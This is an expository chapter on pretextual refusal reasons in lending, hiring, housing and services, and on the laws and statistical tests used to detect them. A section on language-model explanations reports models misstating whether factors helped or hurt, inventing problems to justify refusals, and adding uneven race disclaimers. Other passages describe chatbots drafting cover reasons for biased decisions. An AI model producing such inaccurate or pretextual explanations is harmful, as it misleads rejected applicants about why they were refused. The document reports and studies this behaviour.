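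Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone does not solve the problem. If a penalty applies when *either* of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place. Neither would then count as a reason, even though together they caused the penalty.

Shanklin and colleagues find that the regulation supports some choices more than others. Since a notice explains why an applicant missed the standard for approval, it makes sense to compare that applicant with someone who barely met it. Wells Fargo's method allows this comparison, although its published example used a much stronger profile. The regulation does not settle how to divide a joint effect among the factors that produce it.

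This uncertainty matters for pretext because a lender could run several defensible explanation methods and print whichever reasons look best. That would resemble fairwashing, except that each explanation might be accurate by some recognised test. Choosing one method before any applications arrive would remove much of the temptation.

### The bureau's guidance and its withdrawal

The CFPB addressed complex models in two policy statements, called circulars. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it took the position that lenders had to give specific reasons for refusing credit even if their algorithms were too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately.

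Under the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), lenders could use the checklist of common reasons on the bureau's sample form only if it contained their actual reasons. The form also has a space for other reasons. If an algorithm refused someone credit because of their profession, for example, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough, even if the lender believed that the profession predicted low earnings. A lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of where they shopped would probably have to say more than "purchasing history".

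The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) withdrew 67 guidance documents, including both circulars, on May 12, 2025. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) describes the withdrawal as not necessarily final, because the bureau was still reviewing its guidance. NCLC (2025) advises consumer lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court.

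The withdrawal changed less than it might seem to, because the circulars had never imposed legal requirements of their own and much of the 2023 one quoted rules that still stand. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* still requires accurate reasons and forbids leaving out a principal one. Under another official comment, quoted in the 2023 circular, a lender can't satisfy the rule by ticking the closest reason on the form. Shanklin and colleagues point out that the 2026 amendment that ended disparate impact under Regulation B did not change the notice duties.

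Lenders and applicants no longer have the bureau's view of particular cases, such as that of an applicant refused because of their profession. A lender could now argue more freely that "insufficient projected income" is specific enough. That argument looks weak, because Regulation B still requires the lender to state the factor it considered, and the model used the applicant's profession. The regulation also has no exception for models that their users don't understand.

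### Earnest's drop-down menu

State attorneys general can also act on inaccurate notices. The 2025 Massachusetts settlement with the student lender Earnest drew attention mainly for its claims about biased AI models, but it also covered the company's notices. The Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance* describes the alleged problems with those notices.

When Earnest's employees refused an applicant manually, they picked one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. At various times the menu lacked reasons that had affected decisions, so employees chose other ones instead. Earnest also used a model to generate reasons automatically, but it sometimes failed to produce a specific one. An employee then had to work out why the lending model had refused the applicant, but could not see how it had reached its decision.

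The missing reasons included some of the educational factors in Earnest's models. One was the *cohort default rate*, the average rate at which borrowers from a particular college default on their loans. Earnest used it in its refinancing model until September 2017. The attorney general alleged that this factor penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. A gap in the menu could therefore keep applicants from learning about a factor under suspicion, even if no employee meant to hide it.

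The attorney general alleged that choosing a substitute reason violated ECOA and Regulation B, and that the inaccurate notices were also unfair and deceptive under state law. Earnest denied all the allegations, and no court ruled on them. The settlement payment also covered several other practices, so it is weak evidence of how much an inaccurate notice costs a lender.

The allegations still show how an ordinary office system can produce cover reasons. An employee who must choose from a list that omits the real reason has to give a false one, even if the person who designed the list never thought about discrimination. A language model could describe the real reason in its own words, but only if someone includes that reason in its input.

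### Letting a language model write the explanation

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, tested what happens when language models turn calculated reasons into letters. They used four datasets: German loan applications from the 1970s, a survey of Saudi employees, Portuguese school records and American law school records. For each, they trained a conventional prediction model without protected characteristics, selected 100 people with an unfavourable prediction, and calculated Shapley values for each person.

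For each person, five language models received the three most important factors, the person's other details, and figures for the people who had been accepted. Each model then wrote an explanation of up to 250 words. The researchers used a sixth model to extract the claims from these explanations, then checked the claims against the calculations. For example, they checked whether the explanation correctly said that a factor had helped or hurt the person.

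| Model | Direction correct, German loans | Direction correct, all four datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.0% | 98.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.7% | 94.4% |
| Mistral Large | 81.0% | 89.7% |
| Ministral 14B | 67.8% | 76.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.5% | 71.2% |

In 86% of these errors, the language model presented something that had helped the person as a reason against them. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such a statement a *plausible falsehood*. In the German data, for example, the prediction model treated having no checking account as favourable. That sounds wrong, so the weaker language models often reported it as unfavourable. A lender that repeated this error in a refusal notice would be citing a factor that had counted in the applicant's favour.

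Sometimes none of the three factors supported the unfavourable decision that the models had been asked to justify. Two of the models then invented problems, writing to students who had never failed a class that they had faced challenges in the past.

These errors affected some groups more than others. GPT-4o mini tended to name the state of an applicant's checking account as the main factor, whatever the calculations showed. It was the main factor for 57% of the men in the German data but only 38% of the women, so the model was right about the main factor for 90% of the men and 65% of the women. The researchers attribute such gaps to differences in the files, not to the models reacting to a person's sex, so removing the word "female" from a file would not fix them.

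Protected characteristics affected what some explanations covered. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given the race of law school applicants, it added a statement that race and gender had played no role to 38% of explanations for non-white applicants and 12% of those for white applicants. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white, the figure for those applicants fell to 10%. The disclaimers took up space, and explanations for non-white applicants covered 14.7% of the less important factors when the model was given their race, compared with 28.0% when it wasn't.

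Such a disclaimer is also risky for a lender. The language model can repeat the information in its instructions about the prediction model, but it cannot determine whether an employee later considered the applicant's race.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 showed no significant group differences when they had no access to protected characteristics. That is encouraging, but 100 people per dataset is too few to rule out small gaps. The study used only one set of instructions, and only one of its four datasets concerned credit. To protect customers' data, a bank might prefer a small model that it can run on its own computers, but the smaller models made the most mistakes.

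A lender can avoid most of these problems by not asking the model for a narrative. Under Regulation B, a notice could state the reasons as "proportion of available credit in use" and "length of credit history", if those were the principal ones. A letter that expands them into three paragraphs may be easier to read, but each added sentence could introduce a false statement.

### True reasons that lead to another refusal

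A notice can give a true reason and still be of little use to the applicant. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family applying for public housing. The family has more than the $100,000 in assets that the rules allow and also owns a suitable home. Either fact is enough for a refusal, but the language model Gemma 4 12B mentioned only the assets. If the family reduced its assets and applied again, it would still be refused because of the home.

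Arunkumar V tested 20 language models on seven sets of rules covering computer access and US public benefits. The models received the rules and the decision, then explained the refusal. An explanation passed if changing some or all of the facts it cited, but not the person's request, could reverse the decision. When several reasons applied, explanations from the five leading commercial models passed 92% to 99% of the time, and those from the 11 smallest models passed 23% to 70%. With four or more separate reasons, the commercial models' average fell to 84%.

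When credit was refused for several reasons, checking whether the cited reason was true separated useful explanations from useless ones no better than chance. Another language model separated them much better when asked whether acting on the explanation would work. Telling the original model to list every rule that applied also helped, particularly with weaker models.

These rules are more like a lender's automatic refusals, where one fact is decisive, than a scorecard, where a strong factor can make up for a weak one. But an incomplete notice could also mislead the scorecard applicant. If it named only utilization, she could raise her utilization score to the average and still have just 110 points. Regulation B doesn't require the lender to tell her how to qualify, but it does require the notice to include length of history.

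Incomplete notices also make it harder to tell honest lenders from dishonest ones. A borrower who fixes the stated problem, applies again and receives a different reason may suspect a pretext, and courts treat changing explanations as evidence of one. But the cause might be a language model that stopped after the first true reason. If the second reason was already in the original file, the borrower can fairly ask why the first notice left it out.

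### When a person overrides the score

Suppose the scorecard applicant had scored 128 points, three above the pass mark. A loan officer refuses her anyway because of her religion, then has the lender's software prepare the notice. The software compares her points with the usual averages and lists utilization as her weakest factor. The notice describes her score accurately, but her score did not cause the refusal, because she passed.

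Under Regulation B, if an applicant passes the scoring stage and a person then refuses them, the notice must give reasons drawn from the factors that person reviewed, even if the scorecard also included them. If the score falls in a grey area and a person makes the final decision, the reasons must come from both stages. The officer's notice is therefore unlawful, as is the refusal. An accurate notice would have to mention the applicant's religion, which few officers would put in writing.

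The notice would not reveal the problem, because Regulation B does not require it to give the pass mark or say that a person intervened. The technical tests of faithfulness would not reveal it either. Shanklin and colleagues consider only refusals made by a model and its threshold, without human intervention. By those tests, the officer's notice could perfectly explain the applicant's score even though that score met the pass mark.

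Earnest's records are evidence that overrides are a real concern. The company's written policy required senior approval for exceptions to its models' recommendations, but according to the attorney general, individual underwriters could in practice override both decisions and interest rates until 2018. Earnest had no written policy on how to make exceptions and no practice of recording them. Staff discussed individual underwriters' biases in internal messages, although the attorney general did not allege that anyone had used the notices to hide discrimination.

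Overrides in an applicant's favour are even harder to detect from a notice. Suppose the loan officer follows the scorecard when rejecting applicants of one religion but makes exceptions for those of another. A rejected applicant with 120 points receives an accurate notice, because her low score did lead to her refusal. The officer discriminated by approving someone of the other religion with the same score, but the rejected applicant's notice covers only her own file. Earnest's underwriters could likewise offer better terms to applicants with jobs at top law firms, even when their scores called for higher interest rates.

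The settlement requires Earnest to document its algorithmic lending decisions and keep those records for four years. Earnest must also keep data on each application, including the model's prediction, how the company used that prediction and whether it approved the loan. An investigator with that data could look for applicants who were refused despite passing the model, or approved despite failing it.

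## Refusals of jobs, homes and services

An American lender that refuses a loan must give its principal reasons, at least to an applicant who asks. Employers, landlords and shops can usually turn people away without giving a reason, so they need no cover reason until somebody complains, and the person they turned away has no stated reason to check.

### Jobs

No general federal rule makes a private employer tell applicants why it rejected them. The main exception is the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which applies when an employer uses a background report. Before rejecting someone even partly because of the report, the employer must send them a copy and a summary of their rights. After rejecting them, it must name the company that supplied the report and explain how to get a free copy and dispute mistakes. It must also state that the company did not make the decision and can't explain it. The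 Act doesn't require the employer to explain the decision either.

The applicant learns where some of the information came from but not how the employer weighed it, which can be misleading. Suppose an employer rejects a 58-year-old mainly because of her age, but her background report also shows an old shoplifting conviction, and the employer sends the FCRA notice. She will probably assume that the employer rejected her because of the conviction, although the employer never wrote that.

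A few states go further when an employer fires someone. In Minnesota, if the worker asks in writing within 15 working days, the employer must give the truthful reason within another 10, and the worker can't sue for libel over the answer. Missouri has a similar law, but neither covers applicants who were turned down for a job.

### Homes

A landlord who refuses someone because of a tenant-screening report must give the same notice afterwards, but doesn't have to provide a copy of the report beforehand. The Fair Housing Act forbids refusing tenants because of race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, disability or having children, but it doesn't require landlords to give reasons.

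The Fair Housing Act directly outlaws one common cover reason, the false claim that a home is unavailable, when a landlord makes it because of race or another protected trait. In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court let a Black woman sue over this lie even though she was testing the company and never meant to rent. The Act has no matching rule for a letter that invents a problem with someone's income, so the applicant has to use the false reason as evidence that the refusal itself was discriminatory.

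A public housing authority that denies someone a voucher, a federal subsidy that pays part of the rent, must briefly state why. Washington State also requires private landlords to give written reasons for refusing an applicant. But its standard form consists mostly of boxes to tick, such as information from a previous landlord, so a landlord can tick a box that is true and still hide the real reason.

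Automated replies can turn people away before they apply. In September 2023 Open Communities, a fair housing group near Chicago, sued the property manager Harbor Group Management and PERQ, the company that supplied its leasing software. The group alleged that the software automatically rejected people who asked whether they could pay with a housing voucher. Federal law doesn't protect voucher holders as such, so the federal claim was that the policy disproportionately affected Black renters. Illinois law had banned discrimination by source of income since the start of 2023. The parties settled in early 2024, so no court ruled on the allegations.

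The reason the software gave in that dispute seems to have been the real one, which made the alleged policy easy to document. If a model had politely cited high demand to every voucher holder instead, there would have been much less evidence for a complaint. Open Communities would then have had to send matched enquiries, with and without vouchers, to detect the same policy.

### Services

Three kinds of law cover most refusals of service in the United States. Section 1981, which dates from 1866, gives people of every race the same right to make contracts. Title II of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars discrimination by race, colour, religion or national origin, but not sex, in hotels, restaurants, theatres and similar places. Under Title II a court can order a business to stop discriminating but can't award damages. State public-accommodation laws often cover more businesses and more traits.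 These laws generally don't require a business to give a rejected customer a reason.

When Comcast declined to carry channels from Entertainment Studios, a Black-owned network, it cited weak demand, limited bandwidth and a preference for news and sport. The network sued under Section 1981, alleging that these reasons were pretexts. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that the network had to allege, and eventually prove, that Comcast would have decided differently but for race. The companies settled a few months later. Each of Comcast's reasons could apply to almost any small channel, so the useful test would have been whether Comcast also applied them to white-owned channels of similar size.

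Gregory Selden, a Black man, alleged in a 2016 lawsuit under Title II and other laws that an Airbnb host had told him a room was unavailable. He said the host then accepted both requests he made for the same dates using profiles with photographs of white men. Airbnb's terms required private arbitration, which Selden lost. A federal appeals court upheld the result in 2021, so no court decided why the host had refused him.

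Some people never find out that anyone turned them away. Samantha Liapes, a 48-year-old Californian looking for life insurance, alleged that Facebook's advertising tools kept insurance adverts from her because of her age and sex. In 2023 a California appeals court let her claim go ahead under the state's public-accommodation law, the Unruh Act. A duty to give reasons for refusals would not have helped her, because a business that never shows someone an offer has no refusal to explain.

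### Colorado and Illinois

Some states have added duties for decisions that involve AI. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that would have required companies to give people the principal reasons for adverse decisions, much as lenders must, but it never took effect. After delays, failed amendments and a federal lawsuit, Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement on May 14, 2026, according to National Law Review (2026). The new law applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027, so Coloradans have no rights under it as of December 2026.

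The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), drops the duty to give principal reasons. If a company's automated tool materially influenced a refusal, the company must describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language within 30 days. It must also explain how to request the tool's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data the tool used. The company can withhold trade secrets if it says it is doing so. An applicant could receive all this and still not know what counted against them, unless the attorney general's rules, due by January 1, require more.

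The law also distinguishes between ways of getting a cover reason. It covers a tool only if the output affects the outcome, and it excludes tools used only to communicate decisions or to draft or summarise material for human review. A landlord who let a chatbot rank applicants would owe notice, but one who rejected an applicant because of ethnicity and then asked a chatbot for a letter about income probably would not, since the chatbot did not affect the decision.

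That second landlord might claim an exemption for general-purpose chatbots. It applies only if nobody markets, configures or intends the technology for such decisions and its terms of use forbid them. A landlord who uses a chatbot to pick tenants presumably intends it for that purpose, so the exemption looks hard to claim.

Applicants may get more from their right to ask for a human review. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, and must look at the available primary evidence rather than simply default to the tool's output. This is stricter than having a manager read a model's neutral criticism of a résumé and agree with it. But companies only have to offer the review "to the extent commercially reasonable", and a large employer may argue that it can't reasonably review thousands of rejections.

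Only the attorney general can enforce Colorado's rewritten AI law, and companies may in some cases have 60 days to fix a violation first, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026). The law firm ZwillGen says the new version also drops the old one's duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination, although ordinary anti-discrimination law still applies.

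Since January 1, 2026, Illinois law has required employers to tell people when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, but Inside Privacy's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Seeks Public Comment* (2026) notes that the statute does not specify what the notice must contain. Draft rules would have required details such as the product's name, its purpose and the data it collects, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. The draft's list did not include the reason for a rejection. The state temporarily withdrew the draft in June, but the duty to give notice stayed in effect, according to Seyfarth's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026).

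The other half of the Illinois law may do more to counter pretexts. It bars employers from using AI in a way that has the effect of discriminating, and from using postcodes as a proxy for a protected group. A claimant who can show a discriminatory effect does not have to disprove the employer's stated reason.

### European rights to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. They can also ask for a person to intervene and contest the result, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out. For years scholars disputed whether these rights amounted to a right to an explanation of an individual decision.

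The EU's Court of Justice largely settled that in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her insufficiently creditworthy. The Court held that she could demand a clear explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a mathematical formula or a description of every step would not. If the agency claimed that the information was a trade secret, it would have to give it to a regulator or court, which would weigh her interests against the agency's.

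The words "actually applied" require a faithful explanation. A chatbot's plausible paragraph about unstable finances would not meet that standard unless it matched how the agency had calculated the score. The suggestion about different data also gives a regulator a claim to test. If the agency wrote that two more years at the same address would have produced a pass, someone could change that entry and run the check again.

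*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) stresses that the GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted this to include a credit score, which it treats as a decision in itself when a lender or other company relies heavily on it. But the rules don't cover a landlord who personally rejects someone and asks a chatbot to write the letter.

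Article 86 of the EU's AI Act can also cover decisions in which a person took part. It applies when a deployer relies on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those for recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits. An affected person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes these explanations as covering the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The Act's high-risk list does not name ordinary tenant selection, so a private landlord's tool may fall outside it unless the tool also assesses creditworthiness.

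Article 86 formally already applies, but it is less clear when it will start to matter. In July 2026 the EU postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) explains, provisions that the EU did not postpone kept their original dates, and the Act became generally applicable on August 2, 2026. The amending text on EUR-Lex does not postpone Article 86.

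The same text exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the postponed rules begin from everything in the Act except its outright bans, unless their design changes significantly after that. Systems for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. Read literally, this could free an employer from Article 86 for a hiring tool it uses today and never substantially changes. The rules for classifying a system as high-risk also don't apply until December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *The Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) tells employers that most rights and duties for such tools don't apply until then, and it doesn't list Article 86 among those already in force. A rejected applicant can make the request now, but an employer has respectable arguments for refusing it.

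| Law | Position in December 2026 | What a rejected person can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Applies from January 1, 2027 | What the decision was and what role the tool played |
| Illinois's HB 3773 | In force since January 1, 2026 | That the employer used AI |
| GDPR access right | In force | How a solely automated decision used their data |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Formally applies since August 2, 2026, but may not yet reach existing systems | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

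None of these laws directly covers a person who decides alone and uses a model only to write the reason. Europe's rules on proof matter more in such cases.

### Who has to prove what

Under EU equality directives, a claimant must first establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The employer must then prove that it did not discriminate. The race directive applies the same rule to housing and services. Section 136 of the UK's Equality Act 2010 is similar. If a court could find discrimination in the absence of any other explanation, it must do so unless the defendant shows that it did not discriminate.

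This differs from *McDonnell Douglas*, under which an American employer only has to produce evidence of a lawful reason. If the evidence about motive is evenly balanced, an American claimant loses, while in Europe the employer loses once the burden has shifted.

Suppose the 58-year-old warehouse planner had applied to a British company. The interview note about how long she would stay, and the choice of a much younger man who also lacked experience with remote teams, might be enough to shift the burden of proof, so that the company would have to prove her age played no part in the rejection. The chatbot's memo would be weak evidence of that, because it gives reasons that nobody recorded before the decision. The company would lose if her age was one of the reasons for the rejection, even if her software skills really were limited.

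A claimant still has to get past the first stage. In *Royal Mail v Efobi* (2021), a Black postman born in Nigeria had been turned down for more than 30 management and technical jobs at the company. Royal Mail did not call the people who had rejected him as witnesses. The UK Supreme Court ruled that the tribunal did not have to count this against the company, and that he had not proved enough to shift the burden. An employer with little evidence against it may therefore be safer saying nothing than offering a polished reason that the claimant can attack.

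Giving no reason for a rejection can also be risky for an employer. Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer, applied twice for a software job at a German company that never interviewed her or told her why. In *Meister* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that she had no right to know whether the company had hired someone else. But it also held that national courts could count a complete refusal to disclose information among the facts supporting a presumption of discrimination, along with others such as the match between her qualifications and the advertisement.

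Claimants in Britain could once send employers a statutory questionnaire, and tribunals could draw conclusions from evasive answers. Parliament abolished the questionnaires in 2014, but tribunals can still consider how an employer responds to questions.

### Whether a duty to give reasons helps

Alcorn (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making in Employment*, wants US law to require logs, explanations and a chance to appeal when employers use automated systems. He would also make employers disclose more once claimants have shown a significant disparity. The main argument for a duty to explain is that it commits the employer to a reason. An employer that has given no reason can choose one after seeing the applicant's evidence. If it has already written "too little experience with planning software", it can't easily switch to "poor references" once she proves her experience,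 because she can use the change as evidence of pretext.

Autofit ran into this problem. It had told the unemployment office that the reason was talk about pay, which made its later story about sales hard to believe.

However, a duty to give reasons also creates a demand for cover reasons. After *Batson* required prosecutors to explain challenged jury strikes, a handout supplied North Carolina prosecutors with reasons to give. A chatbot can now supply reasons to any manager, and these might persuade some rejected applicants who would otherwise have suspected discrimination that there was none.

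In a 1999 review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people think more self-critically when they know, before forming a view, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose opinions they don't know. People who learn this only after committing themselves tend to defend what they have already decided. A manager who must record reasons before making an offer may therefore decide more carefully than one who is asked for them by human resources a week later. The second manager is more likely to look for a defence, which a chatbot can easily provide.

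A duty to give reasons can also be designed to limit the use of stock reasons. Washington State's General Rule 37, which its supreme court adopted in 2018, treats some traditional grounds for striking jurors as presumptively invalid, including distrust of the police. If a lawyer cites body language or inattention, the judge or the other side must be able to confirm it. The objecting party doesn't have to prove deliberate discrimination. A similar rule for employment might bar "poor fit" as a reason unless the employer had defined fit in writing beforehand.

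Some critics would change what counts as an explanation. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) applies the idea of "justifiable AI" to credit scoring and finds methods that generate explanations inadequate. Asking whether a decision is justified would catch arbitrary refusals. But on its own it would do little against pretext, because a pretext can be a good justification.

Lawmakers have mostly tried to regulate what AI systems produce, for example by requiring tests or audits. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* surveys 75 state and federal bills on AI discrimination, and more than 80% of them do this. This approach avoids relying on anyone's stated reason, but the chapter warns that such rules raise the same constitutional doubts as disparate impact law.

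A duty to give reasons probably helps if decision-makers must record their reasons early and in terms that someone with access to the files can check. Otherwise, it may mainly lead to better-written refusal letters.

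## Finding pretext in patterns across decisions

Almost every applicant has some weakness, so one letter refusing someone for late rent payments reveals little about the landlord's motive. A hundred letters from the same landlord reveal more, because each implies a standard, and the landlord's other decisions show whether everyone had to meet it.

Investigators can look for such patterns by sending matched applications, comparing the results of real ones, or testing the stated reason as if it were a rule.

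### Paired testing

A paired test is a counterfactual test of people instead of models. Researchers send a decision-maker matched applications, for example under names that suggest different ethnicities. The decision-maker can't explain treating the applicants differently by citing a weakness they share. Gregory Selden ran a small paired test when he repeated his request to an Airbnb host for the same dates, using white men's photographs.

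A single pair of applications proves little, because a recruiter may lose an email. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters therefore sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 of the largest American companies. They chose up to 125 entry-level vacancies per company, each in a different county, and sent each vacancy four pairs of applications. One applicant in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. They varied sex, age and other details at random so that these would even out across the experiment.

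Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days. Black names lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, from roughly 25% to 23%. The gap varied widely between companies, and the most discriminatory fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts Black applicants lost.

Men and women did equally well on average, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women. Applicants whose graduation dates implied they were over 40 lost 0.6 points.

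Identifying which companies discriminate is harder than measuring average discrimination. A company with 125 vacancies received about 1,000 applications, 500 with each kind of name. In a simple comparison of groups that size, a gap of less than about 5 percentage points could easily be chance. Kline and colleagues got more precise results by comparing applicants for the same vacancy and using the pattern across all 108 companies. Because they tested so many companies, they limited the expected share of false accusations to 5%. They identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, of which about one might be a false accusation. By the same standard, they identified one company as discriminating against men and none as discriminating against women.

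Kline and colleagues think such statistics alone might not win a disparate treatment case but could help regulators choose whom to investigate. The experiment covered only the first contact with applicants for entry-level jobs. Researchers can't easily send invented applicants to interviews, and a real applicant can't learn from a paired test why an employer rejected them.

### Regression on outcomes

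Real applicants differ in many ways at once. *Regression* is a statistical method for estimating how much each difference matters while holding the others fixed. A simple version for loans looks like this:

chance of refusal = a + b × group + c × credit score + d × debt ratio + …

*Group* is 1 for applicants from the group under study and 0 for everyone else. The other factors are *controls*. If b is 0.02, the lender refuses people in that group 2 percentage points more often than others with the same credit score, debt ratio and so on.

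*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) applies this method to nearly 9 million American mortgage applications from 2018 and 2019. It uses confidential data that lenders report under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, including credit scores and the recommendations of automated underwriting software. The software assesses applications for the main government-backed loan programmes without using race or neighbourhood, and lenders can override its recommendations.

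The table gives the gap in refusals between each group and white applicants, in percentage points. The last column gives the gap in the software's own negative recommendations.

| Group | Lenders, no controls | Lenders, same software recommendation | Lenders, all controls | Software, same financial controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 9.1 | 4.3 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Hispanic | 2.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
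| Asian | 1.2 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0.2 |

Differences in finances explain most of the gap for Black applicants, but 2 points remain. Discrimination or something in the files that the data leave out, such as savings, could explain those 2 points. The software doesn't use race, yet it recommended against Black applicants 1.5 points more often than against white applicants with similar recorded finances, so their files must have differed in ways that the researchers couldn't observe. Unobserved differences are a weaker explanation for Hispanic and Asian applicants, for whom the software's gap almost disappeared.

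The researchers also measured how strict each large lender was with white applicants. Among the strictest third of lenders, the unexplained gap for Black applicants was 3.8 points, compared with 0.7 among the most lenient. Bhutta and colleagues infer that strict lenders apply tougher standards on unrecorded factors, and that the 2-point figure overstates disparate treatment. This is plausible, but a lender that often refuses applicants the software would accept also has more chances to do so unevenly.

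The choice of controls can greatly change the measured gap. *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial* (2026) used public data on more than 30 million applications from 2018 to 2024 and found a gap of 7.8 points between Black and white applicants after controlling for the lender and recorded finances. The public data omit credit scores, but the studies also cover different years and loans, so the missing scores may not explain the whole difference between their results. Still, an applicant's lawyer and a lender's lawyer could each find a respectable study to cite.

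### Controls that hide discrimination

An analysis of lending decisions can make an honest lender look biased if it omits a legitimate factor. It can also hide bias if it controls for the wrong factor, such as a *tainted* control, which the decision-maker's own bias has already affected.

The FDIC, the agency that insures American bank deposits, gives an example in its fair-lending examination procedures. A lender counts one applicant's short-term overtime pay, which lowers his debt-to-income ratio to 42%, and approves him. It ignores the overtime pay of an applicant from another group, records her ratio as 46%, and refuses her for insufficient income. The recorded ratios make the refusal look justified, but if the lender had counted her overtime too, her ratio would have been 41%, lower than his. A regression that used the recorded ratios would treat the result of the discrimination as a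 reason for the refusal.

Bhutta and colleagues checked whether lenders were understating minority incomes by using a survey that asked mortgage borrowers about their income. If lenders were doing so, minority borrowers should have reported more than the lender's figure unusually often, and they did not. However, the survey included only people who had obtained a mortgage, so it couldn't show whether lenders had understated the incomes of people they refused. Black borrowers in the survey were nearly 10 percentage points more likely than similar white borrowers to have redone paperwork because of processing delays. A lender that gives some applicants less help may later refuse them because their files are in fact incomplete.

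Employers have tainted controls too, such as performance ratings written by the manager accused of bias. A language model can create a tainted control by giving applicants a "communication" score that depends partly on their names. An analyst who compares applicants with equal scores will miss that bias.

A control variable can also reflect discrimination by someone other than the lender. An applicant may have a low credit score because a previous employer discriminated against her and she fell behind on her bills. An analyst testing whether the lender treated similar applicants alike should still control for the score, since the lender didn't cause it. The result will understate how much discrimination has harmed her overall. Running the regression with and without a doubtful control shows how much the estimate depends on it, but someone still has to find out who produced the number and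 how.

### The consistency test

Regression estimates whether group membership affected decisions, whatever reasons the decision-maker gave. The *consistency test* treats the stated reason as a rule and checks whether the decision-maker applied it to everyone it fits.

Suppose a landlord tells rejected applicants by letter that their credit scores were below 650. An investigator finds 200 past applicants with scores below 650, 100 from each of two ethnic groups. The landlord refused 30 in one group and 60 in the other. Every letter is accurate, but the landlord also accepted 110 applicants with scores below 650, so the threshold does not fully explain the refusals.

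To check whether chance could explain the gap between the groups, the investigator divides it by the amount of random variation to expect. The overall refusal rate is 90 out of 200, or 0.45:

z = (0.60 − 0.30) / √(0.45 × 0.55 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 4.3

Statisticians usually treat a z above 1.96 as significant. If the landlord treated the groups alike, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about one time in 50,000.

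Suppose a smaller landlord had only ten such applicants from each group and refused three in one and six in the other. The refusal rates are the same as the large landlord's, but z is only about 1.3. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in five by this formula, and more than one time in three by an exact calculation, which is more reliable for small numbers. At these rates, the result would be significant only with about 22 applicants below the threshold in each group. Most small landlords and employers will never have that many, so they can discriminate as much as the large landlord without producing a significant result.

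Pooling small landlords' files can help. If ten small landlords use the same letting agent and have the same refusal rates, their combined files give the same result as the large landlord's. That result would justify investigating the agent, but it wouldn't establish which of the ten landlords had discriminated.

Even a z of 4.3 does not prove pretext. The landlord may accept people with low scores if they have a guarantor, and guarantors may be more common in one group. One group's scores may also fall further below 650. The investigator can repeat the comparison among applicants without guarantors, or among those with scores between 600 and 650. If the gap disappears, the landlord probably had another rule and described it badly. If it remains, the landlord has to explain why the threshold mattered more for one group.

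The test misses a landlord who chooses a threshold because few members of a particular group can meet it, then applies it consistently to everyone. By contrast, when a landlord ignores the threshold at random, the stated reason is unreliable but the groups fare equally.

### How bank examiners compare files

American bank examiners use a version of this test that doesn't depend on a z score. Under the FDIC procedures, which several agencies adopted in 2009, examiners concentrate on applicants who are neither clearly qualified nor clearly unqualified, because discrimination is more likely in those cases. For each reason the lender gave, they rank the refused applicants from the group under study, starting with the one who came closest to meeting the standard, called the *benchmark*. They then look for approved applicants from the comparison group who were no better qualified than the benchmark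 on that point.

Suppose a bank refused three women with debt ratios of 44%, 47% and 52%, saying they had too much debt, but approved four men with ratios of 39%, 43%, 46% and 49%. The woman at 44% is the benchmark. The men at 46% and 49% had higher ratios than she did, and the man at 49% was also above the woman at 47%. The examiner can ask the bank to explain these specific pairs of files. The method would work the same way if the sexes were reversed.

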